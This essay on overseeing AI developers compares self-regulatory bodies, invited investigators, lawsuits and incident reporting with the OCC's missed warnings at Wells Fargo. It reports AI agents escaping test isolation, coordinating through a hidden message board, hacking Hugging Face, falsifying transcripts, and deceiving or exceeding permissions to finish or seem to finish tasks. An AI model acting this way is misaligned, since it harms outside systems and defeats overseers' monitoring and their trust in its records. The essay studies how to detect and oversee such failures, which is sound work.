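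Thomas would fund all this with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single developer would then have much leverage over the budget. The separation would be imperfect, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

The supervising agency would approve every rule and the SRO's budget. It could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules against developers directly and penalise the SRO for neglecting its duty. Thomas expects these powers to keep the SRO active, because the industry would rather write a rule than have the government write it. He also expects companies to want their rivals examined, since any rule will cost some of them more than others.

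### Objections to self-regulation

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. An independent majority on the board helps, but the article notes a worry that such members can acquire conflicts of interest over time and drift away from the public's priorities. It also raises the problem of secrecy, which applies to AI in particular. Tests of a frontier model's hacking ability would soon produce national security secrets, which examinations of stockbrokers have never done. The body would attract spies, and it might be unable to publish its most important findings.

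Some conservatives object to SROs of any kind. A year earlier, the Washington Examiner had itself published an article that argued for abolishing them and described them as opaque private bodies exercising powers that belong to the government.

Thomas replies that every kind of regulator risks capture, and that an SRO at least lets the board and the agency check each other. That is fair, but the agency may also bring back political influence. He would build the agency around the government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office. If this centre approved the SRO's rules and could veto its board members, a president could influence the SRO heavily without dismissing anyone. Thomas would make the agency give reasons for changing a rule, consult the public when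 it requests one, and answer to the courts in a dispute. Those safeguards should slow down an agency that wants to interfere, but they do less to prevent an agency from approving weak rules.

An SRO's examiners might also develop the checklist habits that Tarullo found in bank examiners. Higher pay might attract people who are better at spotting trouble, but it doesn't change what happens to them when they report it.

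### What became of the executive order

The Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for the makers of the most advanced models, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. President Trump does not appear to have signed it since. Instead, the White House announced a voluntary pact at the end of September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Before the pact's release, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a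 new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement.

More details followed on 4 December. The companies will set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and will also hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House statement.

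Like the SRO plans, the pact lets the industry write the standards. But it seems to lack an agency that could reject a weak standard or write a better one, and Thomas's design depends heavily on that threat. A signed order would have supplied only part of that design, because he says only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the agreed standards.

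The administration had already shown that it preferred voluntary arrangements. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that a June order set up voluntary pre-release testing with a thirty-day window, and expressly ruled out using that part to create mandatory licensing. Some of those involved had pushed for compulsory testing, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, secured the voluntary version.

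### Investigators whom the company invites

How much an outside auditor can learn depends on the terms the company accepts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face hack from inside OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in some detail.

Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had put together the data and pointed out gaps. OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

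The team's investigation covered only seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation of the hack, and its planned fixes. The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access the model either.

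OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR states at the front that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The limits still affected what readers could check, because OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100.

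METR argues that the exercise set a strong precedent, and there are good reasons to agree. OpenAI let the researchers in although no law required it to. They began work within weeks of the hack, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. They understood the technology, and they got better data when they asked for it. A new government agency would probably have found it hard to match this.

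Critics object that an investigator who needs the company's permission can't be fully independent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so an evaluator can assess only what it is allowed to see. Some readers of METR's report went further and said the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could edit it and would decide whether to invite anyone next time.

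METR's own account partly supports this objection. The researchers write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They were honest to say so and their motive was decent, but bank examiners who soften a finding to stay on good terms with a bank could justify it in much the same way.

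The narrow scope may be a bigger problem than the redactions for anyone looking for many small failures. A team that examines one incident over eighteen days can explain that incident well, but to tell whether it is part of a pattern, the team would need the earlier and later incidents that OpenAI left out.

### Turning invitations into audits

Several current proposals would keep the outside experts but reduce the company's control over them. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate three jobs that a self-regulatory organisation might combine: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, but would not fund the work of defining safety. The proposal warns, however, that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued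 on one day provides little evidence about a system that keeps changing.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. He points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems, which auditors could presumably start from. This is sensible as long as the auditors also check actual cases, which the OCC's examiners seldom did at Wells Fargo.

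Auditors would need better access than METR had. If Anthropic kept its promise of employee-level access, that would address much of the objection about scope, and the embedded auditors that California is considering might see problems build up over months. But under the September pact the companies will hire their own auditor, so the comparison with credit ratings applies here too. It would be safer for a public body to choose the auditor and receive the full report, even if the company paid.

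### Courts and public disclosure

A state can sue a company without its consent and without setting up a regulator first. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He is elected, so the president can't dismiss him, and his complaint is public, unlike an MRA.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the hack was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known flaws. In the weeks before the hack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The complaint says OpenAI learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured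 the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has yet tested them. One is particularly relevant to a developer with many small failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, legal pressure revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had.

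SB 53 did not cover the hack, and the suit relies on two much more general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations. He also wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to each pay $2,500 for every violation they committed.

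The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted only the 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe about $400,000, roughly what METR spent on model use in six days. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to customers. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

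OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made extensive and transparent efforts to understand what happened, strengthened its safeguards, and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said it would keep working with the attorney general on standards for the whole industry.

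Pusateri has a point about the industry. If other developers have the same problem, a suit against one company won't show the public how common it is, whereas an SRO or a supervisor could ask all of them at once. He is less persuasive on independent reports, because OpenAI could redact METR's.

The suit also shows how little a subpoena may produce. Bonta's office served one on 30 September. The office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR's three invited researchers had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company will be more open with researchers whose report it can edit than with an official who may sue it. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, but that takes time, and OpenAI's lawyers will contest the requests.

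Bonta had tried negotiation first. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he announced that he had won concessions ensuring the company would prioritise safety, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). About a year later he was suing it for failing to do so. Other states have applied pressure without suing over the hack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded an explanation. Their demand is hard to ignore politically, but it gives them no right to inspect the records.

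### How each would have handled Wells Fargo

A self-regulatory organization for banks would probably have seen the complaints about Wells Fargo's sales practices, because its examiners would have had access much like the OCC's. It is less clear that they would have understood the complaints better than the OCC did. A committee of compliance officers from several banks might have helped if someone from Wells Fargo had told the others how many employees the bank was firing for faking sales, and they had found the number strange.

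Invited investigators would have seen only what the bank chose to show them, and before 2015 its managers had little reason to invite any. Yet outside firms did some of the most thorough work. After federal orders required an independent review, one firm counted the suspect accounts, checking actual results on a scale that no examiner had attempted. Outside investigators may therefore be most useful when an official can make the company hire them.

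A court would have seen nothing until somebody sued. Few customers would sue over such small fees, and most did not know that others had the same grievance.

The duty to act would have been clearest for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Thomas would write that duty into law and let the supervising agency punish the SRO for failing to meet it. But other banks, most of which also cross-sold, would have held nearly half the seats on the SRO's board. Some might have welcomed an examination of a rival that kept reporting record sales, but others would have worried that any limit on sales targets would soon apply to them. AI developers could be similarly tempted to leave a shared bad practice alone, for instance if they were all cutting the time they spend on safety tests.

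Investigators invited by Wells Fargo would have had to report to the bank, but perhaps not to the public. A city or state attorney can choose whether to sue, and can ignore a weak or unpopular case. Los Angeles did sue, but only after the *Los Angeles Times* had done much of the work of finding the problem.

An SRO, backed by the agency, could have ordered the bank to change its practices. The OCC could have done the same but was slow to use its powers, so stronger formal powers alone would probably not have made much difference. Invited investigators could only have made recommendations. A court could have imposed an order, but the Los Angeles case ended in a settlement sixteen months after the city filed it, at the same time as the federal penalties. That was only slightly faster than the OCC, which took seventeen months from its first MRA to its public order. But the city's complaint was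 public from the day it was filed, so customers who read about it could check their accounts while the OCC's findings were still confidential.

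## Can an overseer put small failures together in time?

Overseers of AI developers will probably receive weak signals, meaning reports or events that prove little alone but may reveal a pattern when combined. They will have to find the pattern before it leads to something serious. The OCC's examiners failed to do this at Wells Fargo.

### What the examiners had read

Wells Fargo set up EthicsLine in 2004 so that employees could report suspected misconduct. In December 2009 an OCC examiner read the bank's summary of that year's reports, which listed 521 alleged violations of sales integrity. The next summary listed 667. Treasury OIG's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020) gives both figures, which look like running totals for the year. If so, about 146 complaints arrived in the last quarter, slightly fewer than the average of 174 in the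 first three, so the volume stayed high in 2009 but wasn't surging.

The summaries also reported that, by the end of 2009, 242 employees had resigned or lost their jobs for gaming the sales incentives, often by opening accounts that nobody had asked for. That is more than one departure for every three complaints, though the two figures may not match case by case, since one complaint can name several people. When examiners asked about the complaints in January 2010, a senior executive said there were so many because the bank encouraged people to speak up. That could explain the number of complaints, but not why so many of the accused had to leave.

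Sales gaming was the most common type of EthicsLine referral in the OCC's assessments for 2010, 2011 and 2012. In 2010 and 2012, examiners asked whether the complaints were connected with the bank's record cross-selling, but they reached no conclusion about the root cause in any of the three assessments. The OCC's own reviewers found no sign that examiners had investigated it.

In 2010, during an examination of fraud controls, an examiner tested 14 EthicsLine referrals of various types and found nothing wrong with the data or with how the bank had closed the cases. A clean sample of 14 is weak evidence. If the bank had mishandled one case in ten, a random sample of that size would still have contained no mishandled cases 23% of the time. Even a failure rate of almost one in five would have been hard to rule out. The examiner also chose the cases by judgement rather than at random, and probably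 only a few were about sales. The OCC's reviewers later looked for papers documenting the sample and couldn't find any.

A bigger sample might not have helped much, because the examiner was checking whether the bank had handled each case properly. Wells Fargo could have investigated every complaint fairly and dismissed every guilty employee while its sales targets continued to lead more employees into misconduct.

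### Thirty dismissals among 200,000 employees

In January 2014, executives told the examiners that the bank had dismissed 30 employees, a figure the *Los Angeles Times* had already reported. The examiners considered 30 immaterial for a bank with about 200,000 staff. But all 30 had worked in the Los Angeles region, so the fairer comparison was with the number of branch employees there. The bank's summary for 2009 had also listed eight times as many departures for the same kind of misconduct.

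The bank was partway through a larger investigation. In the summer of 2013 its monitoring staff had found signs that employees were moving customers' money into unauthorised accounts. By the time the investigation ended in 2014, 230 employees had left. The examiners did not learn that number until May 2015.

Even the figure of 230 may have been far too low. In January 2020, the OCC charged five former executives, including Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch division, in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*. According to Treasury OIG, the OCC alleged in the notice that the figure was a misrepresentation because the division had dismissed 1,000 to 2,000 employees a year for sales-related wrongdoing. In its final decisions in January 2025, which followed a 38-day hearing, the OCC concluded that thousands of employees had engaged in misconduct, which is consistent with the allegation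 but doesn't settle the yearly figure.

The number of employees a company dismisses for misconduct depends partly on how hard it has looked for it. An AI developer that reports only a few cases of misbehaviour by its models may likewise not have looked hard. An overseer should ask how many cases the company examined and how it chose them.

### One demand, from 2010 to 2016

In a March 2010 MRA, the OCC told Wells Fargo to build a single company-wide system for managing complaints, which could have exposed the pattern. The bank was supposed to finish by April 2011, but examiners extended the deadline three times, eventually to January 2014. The process the bank developed left out whistleblower referrals, so it would have missed the EthicsLine reports even if it had been ready on time.

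In July 2013 consultants from McKinsey reported that the bank still needed a central way to analyse consumer complaints. The OCC closed the MRA three months later. According to Treasury OIG, the bank had met the most important of the OCC's original requirements, and regulators had come to expect more since then. But the OCC's reviewers wrote that the MRA was closed "without being fully corrected". Examiners moved the unfinished work into a broader MRA on regulatory risk, which gave the bank until January 2016 to improve its complaint process.

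The reviewers seem to be right, because the OCC had to repeat its demand. It issued a new MRA on complaints in June 2015 and put the requirement into its public order in September 2016, six and a half years after first making it.

The bank never refused outright. The examiner in charge justified the last extension by saying that the bank had made substantial progress and that the project now went beyond what the MRA required. An AI developer could similarly delay by repeatedly promising a better incident database. A supervisor could reasonably ask for a crude version by the first deadline, such as a monthly count of incidents by type, and let the company improve it later.

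### Why the examination plan did not change

The OCC gives most attention to whatever it considers riskiest. Examiners told Treasury OIG that deposit accounts had never been a high risk, since banks don't fail because of them. They also said that routine examinations rarely covered sales practices. The examiners had rated sales practices as low risk without measuring the problem, and then didn't measure it because of that rating.

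The examiners were also short of staff. Two enforcement orders, one on money laundering and one on mortgages, took up so many people that the examiner in charge cancelled other examinations. In 2014 new standards for large banks added work. The team that handled compliance said it had nobody to spare to examine sales practices.

The examiners planned their work 6 to 18 months ahead, and they had to justify any change and get senior officials to approve it. So when they discussed the newspaper reports with the bank in January 2014, they added sales practices to the plan for the fiscal year that began that October, and the examination started in February 2015. Treasury OIG replies that the OCC's handbook already allowed examiners to update plans during the year. That is a fair criticism of the OCC as a whole, but an examiner who wanted to change the plan would still have had to persuade several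 people that a low-risk subject was urgent.

Anyone at the OCC who looked for a pattern would have had trouble finding the information. Separate teams for operational, compliance and enterprise-wide risk each reviewed part of the sales problem. The agency kept whistleblower cases in three computer systems, and the only system that covered all the cases did not record their outcomes. Between March 2012 and September 2016, 14 whistleblower cases about sales reached the office that supervised large banks, and the office had no documents on file for eight of them.

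The OCC planned one review to look for trends in complaints across the bank. The work began in November 2011. The letter reporting the results went out in January 2014 and contained no conclusions about trends.

The OCC has since told its large-bank examiners to analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year. A yearly review would probably have caught the problem at Wells Fargo, where the same category had the most cases year after year. It would be much too slow for an AI developer whose models and tests change within weeks.

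### How much pooling can add

Suppose an AI developer has ten teams, and each normally has two incidents a month in which an AI agent does something it is not allowed to do. One month, every team has four.

If incidents are rare and unrelated, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. For a team that averages two incidents, the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ *k*!, which is 13.5% for none, 27.1% for one, 27.1% for two and 18.0% for three. These add up to 85.7%, so a team with nothing wrong will still have four or more incidents about 14% of the time. Each of the ten managers could reasonably put a count that high down to bad luck.

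Someone who sees all ten teams' figures counts 40 incidents where 20 would be normal. With 20 expected, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 19,000 of seeing 40 or more. Bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, even though no team has learned anything new.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Situation | Chance of 40 or more incidents by luck |
|---|---|
| Incidents are unrelated and each team normally has two | about 1 in 19,000 |
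| Each underlying fault causes two incidents | about 1 in 290 |
| Each underlying fault causes four incidents | about 1 in 31 |
| Incidents are unrelated but each team normally has three | about 1 in 22 |

Teams at one developer share models and tools, so a single fault may well cause failures in several places. That fault is worth finding, but it may need only one repair, and it doesn't show that safety work is getting worse everywhere.

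The normal rate is harder to establish. The OCC's examiners apparently had no figure for how many sales complaints to expect at a bank of that size, and the obvious way to get one was to ask other banks. At an AI developer, the normal rate will also keep changing because agents do more work each month. An overseer would do better to count incidents per thousand tasks than per month.

The teams also have to count the same things. If one team records every attempt that a safeguard blocked and another records only the attempts that succeeded, the total means very little. Wells Fargo had a version of this problem. The outside company that first sorted EthicsLine reports often put them in the wrong category, and the bank's investigators had to re-sort them.

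Pooling can also hide trouble. Suppose ten teams usually have two incidents each, but one has eight while the others have their usual two. The total is then 26 instead of the expected 20. A total at least that high happens by chance about 11% of the time, so nobody looking only at the total would worry. The chance of a given team having eight or more incidents is about 1 in 900. An overseer therefore needs each team's figures as well as the total.

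But the more ways an overseer sorts the figures, the more false alarms they will get. Among ten teams with nothing wrong, the chance that at least one has four or more incidents in a month is 79%. An analyst might also sort incidents by model, tool, type of task and time of day. With 200 such groupings, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm every month, the overseer will get two false alarms a month on average. The standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of groupings, which lowers it here to 1 in 20,000. Even the pooled result above would narrowly fail that test. It is usually better to choose a few groupings in advance, or to treat a surprising pattern as a guess and check it against the next month's incidents.

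The examiners at Wells Fargo did not need this arithmetic, because they knew that sales gaming was the top category and suspected the reason. Better statistics might have helped them argue for a change of plan, but the main thing missing was an investigation into the cause.

### Forty-four incidents from several developers

METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face hack, produced the closest thing to a pooled record of AI failures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

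METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests. It had identified more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which an AI agent searched for incidents described in enough detail. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. A Claude model then scored each case for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases had some of both.

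These numbers can't show which developer has the worst problem. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may just have published more. An overseer who ranked companies this way would punish candour, and the companies would soon notice. The catalogue also doesn't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents.

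The collection was still useful because it let METR describe a pattern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Two months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while working on a set of very hard tests. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from a group that none of its models had ever solved.

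METR's pooled record gave some warning. It described the kind of situation in which agents would misbehave, but not where or when, and it did not prevent the hack. A supervisor who read it in May could have asked each developer which of its tests might be impossible and what the agents did when they got stuck.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and, in many of the tests, without internet access. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents were reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team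 opened an incident the next day and repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were dealing with an outage and some exposed credentials, and they fixed both.

The agents started again on 8 July. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, by METR's count. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* points out that this was at least a week after the trouble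 began. OpenAI says an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July led it to make the connection, but California's lawsuit alleges otherwise.

This looks much like Wells Fargo, because in both cases different people saw different parts of the problem and had a limited explanation for each. But OpenAI had about six weeks between the first signs and the attack, whereas the OCC had years. An overseer who planned examinations six months ahead would have missed the whole episode.

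Pooling these events would not have required statistics, because there were only three or four. Somebody had to make sure that the people handling the July outage knew what another team had seen in May. An outside supervisor could have helped by asking for a list of every unexplained event in the tests, although a monthly list might still have come too late.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas at the OCC it was on whoever wanted to change the plan.

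The company also says that if its current monitors had been running on these tests, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It would be more impressive if they caught something they hadn't been tuned to find.

Overseers also have to worry about whether the records are true. None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involved an agent effectively erasing evidence, but in the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Bank examiners had to contend with executives who played down a problem, but not with EthicsLine reports that had been altered.

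### A shared pattern or similar tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers looked back through their own tests. Meta said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and reported three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. An inspector checking a small sample of those runs would almost certainly miss them.

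People disagree about what it means that similar incidents happened at several companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the incidents should be taken extremely seriously because agents at several developers repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised. Mitchell, a critic quoted in the same article, says the developers built agents to hack and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and the agents then hacked. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the hacking possible.

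This is the problem of independence again. If every developer runs similar hacking tests, similar incidents may all come from how people design such tests, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the models would behave the same way elsewhere. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even in a single case, a model may do something bad for harmless reasons, and that researchers who looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons. People would have to fix something in either case, but what they fix would depend on the cause.

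### Investigating the cause

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Developers would keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause. They might trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the company's planned fix would address that cause or only the latest symptom.

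This would take more access than METR had at OpenAI. The researchers would want to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

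The OCC never carried out an investigation like this at Wells Fargo. Such an investigation seems the right response to a serious incident, but it suits many small failures less well. No single unauthorised account would have ranked among the bank's worst incidents, so investigators who started with the worst would never have reached one. An overseer could fix this by also choosing the most frequent type of incident each quarter and asking for its root cause, however minor the individual cases.

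### What developers have to report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industry, where organisations collect reports of near misses as well as accidents and use them to study individual cases and look for patterns. AI has no comparable system, and current incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out the agents' reasoning and other records that investigators would need.

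Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal one that OpenAI never released. The AI Office might therefore have had no right to a report on the hack.

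California and New York have passed reporting laws too, although California's did not cover the hack. At the federal level, developers still largely decide what to disclose, according to Tech Policy Press. Senators were negotiating AI safety legislation in September, IAPP reported. Companies evidently don't disclose everything. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

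Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. In comments reported by Common Dreams, they argue that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. With such a body, investigators would depend less on the company's permission, but they would still start only after something serious had happened.

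None of these duties would bring in many reports of small failures, because they apply to incidents that somebody already considers serious. By Bonta's figures, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control, which suggests how many incidents such a threshold can leave out. The obvious remedy is to require developers to report small incidents and near misses too, in a common format and with the number of tasks their agents performed. This would produce a great many reports. Wells Fargo's EthicsLine received 1,783 in one quarter of 2010, and the OCC learned little from them, so an AI overseer would need staff or software from the start to analyse the reports.

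### How to find out whether pooling works

Nobody seems to have tested whether pooling evidence of small failures gives earlier warning of trouble at AI developers. We already know what to look for in the Wells Fargo and OpenAI cases, so the pattern seems more obvious than it was at the time.

A fairer experiment would use old records and analysts who do not know what happened next. One group would see the incidents from every team at several developers together, and another would see each team's incidents separately. Both would get the records week by week and say when they would investigate or stop a test. The records would have to include many periods when nothing serious followed, so that analysts who always raise an alarm would not score well.

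Pooling would pass the test if the first group raised the alarm sooner without many more false alarms, and if investigators then found a shared cause. In OpenAI's case, the group would have to raise the alarm before 27 June, when an ordinary alert reached on-call staff. One success would not prove much, and serious incidents are still rare, so researchers would also have to count smaller results, such as faults that turned out to affect several teams.

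The OCC could supply evidence from banking now. It finished changing its handbooks in 2018, so its examiners should have years of complaint analyses from every large bank. The agency could publish how often those analyses led to an MRA, how often the concern turned out to be real, and whether examiners acted sooner than they used to.

The test might also show that pooling reports makes little difference. At both Wells Fargo and OpenAI, somebody noticed signs of trouble early and the work went on anyway. If analysts who see one team's records raise the alarm just as soon as those who see every team's, developers and overseers should put less effort into combining reports and more into rules that require somebody to act on them.

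## How much weight should reports from outside carry?

A rule that forces an overseer to act does little good if acting means asking management for an explanation. The OCC's examiners asked Wells Fargo's managers about the complaints and were satisfied with the answers. Over the next few years, former employees, customers, a newspaper and finally a city gave a very different account. These were outside reports, meaning information that reaches an overseer without passing through management.

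### What managers told the examiners

In January 2010 Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the branch division, told examiners that the bank received many complaints about sales gaming mainly because its culture encouraged valid complaints. According to the OCC's reviewers, she added that the bank capped incentive pay in its branches at 10% to 20% of cash pay. The reviewers found no sign that examiners asked for analysis to back this up. Examiners later told Treasury OIG that senior managers' explanations had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed".

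Tolstedt's explanation could have been true. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal hotline reports from US public companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years. A busy hotline can therefore be a good sign, but a bank full of cheating would have one too. Examiners needed a fact that would differ between the two kinds of bank, such as how many complaints turned out to be true.

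The examiners also trusted the bank because of its record. American Banker's *‘Solid reputation’* points out that the record was worse than they implied. In 2011 the Federal Reserve had issued an order over allegations that employees of a Wells Fargo subsidiary falsified mortgage applications. In 2006 Treasury's inspector general had found that the OCC should have issued a public order over the bank's money-laundering controls. OCC examiners had recommended one, but senior officials who had met the bank's chief executive overruled them. The officials acted informally instead, so the bank owed some of its good reputation to the OCC's leniency.

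In 2020 Wells Fargo admitted that its managers' word had been unreliable. It accepted as true the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which says that the information the OCC received during the examinations of February and May 2015 understated both the sales pressure and the scale of the misconduct. Branch-division leaders had also reassured the bank's top management and directors, although an internal investigator had written of "this growing plague" as early as 2004. Wells Fargo's *Board Report* likewise found that these leaders minimised the problem when they had to report it.

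This doesn't prove that Tolstedt misled anyone in January 2010, because the admission about the OCC concerns 2015. But examiners couldn't tell from her answer alone whether she was misleading them. Even an honest chief executive might have passed on false reassurance that he had received himself.

### The newspaper and the city

The *Los Angeles Times* got its first story from a tip in October 2013, when a former branch employee told the reporter Scott Reckard that managers were encouraging the misconduct for which Wells Fargo had just fired him and others. A fired employee has an obvious motive to blame his managers. But the bank's chief security officer, Michael Bacon, who was very well placed to know, recalls telling his boss that the resulting article was neither false nor exaggerated, according to American Banker.

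For a longer investigation that December, the Los Angeles Times (2013) interviewed 28 former and seven current employees who had worked in nine states, and read internal documents and court records. A former manager in the Pacific Northwest described employees talking a homeless woman into opening six accounts with fees of $39 a month. A former Los Angeles banker said managers had told him to falsify angry customers' phone numbers so they wouldn't get satisfaction surveys. The spread across nine states was probably the most useful detail for an examiner, because about 30 dishonest employees around Los Angeles could not explain why former managers in Florida and Texas complained of the same pressure.

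The bank's chief financial officer, Timothy Sloan, told the Los Angeles Times he was not aware of "any overbearing sales culture". American Banker reports that, weeks earlier, he had corresponded with a colleague whose short-term goal was to "limit the damage" of further firings. A letter defending the bank in the Los Angeles Times' *Letters* (2013) cited ethics training, an anonymous reporting line and surveys of staff morale, none of which shows whether employees were opening accounts without permission.

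Also in December, two executives paused the monitoring that had caught employees moving customers' money into unauthorised accounts. They later testified that they didn't want to keep firing people without understanding the cause. When monitoring resumed in July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of doing this, but the bank reviewed only the worst offenders. Firings would therefore have fallen for reasons unrelated to employees' behaviour, misleading any examiner who used them to measure the problem.

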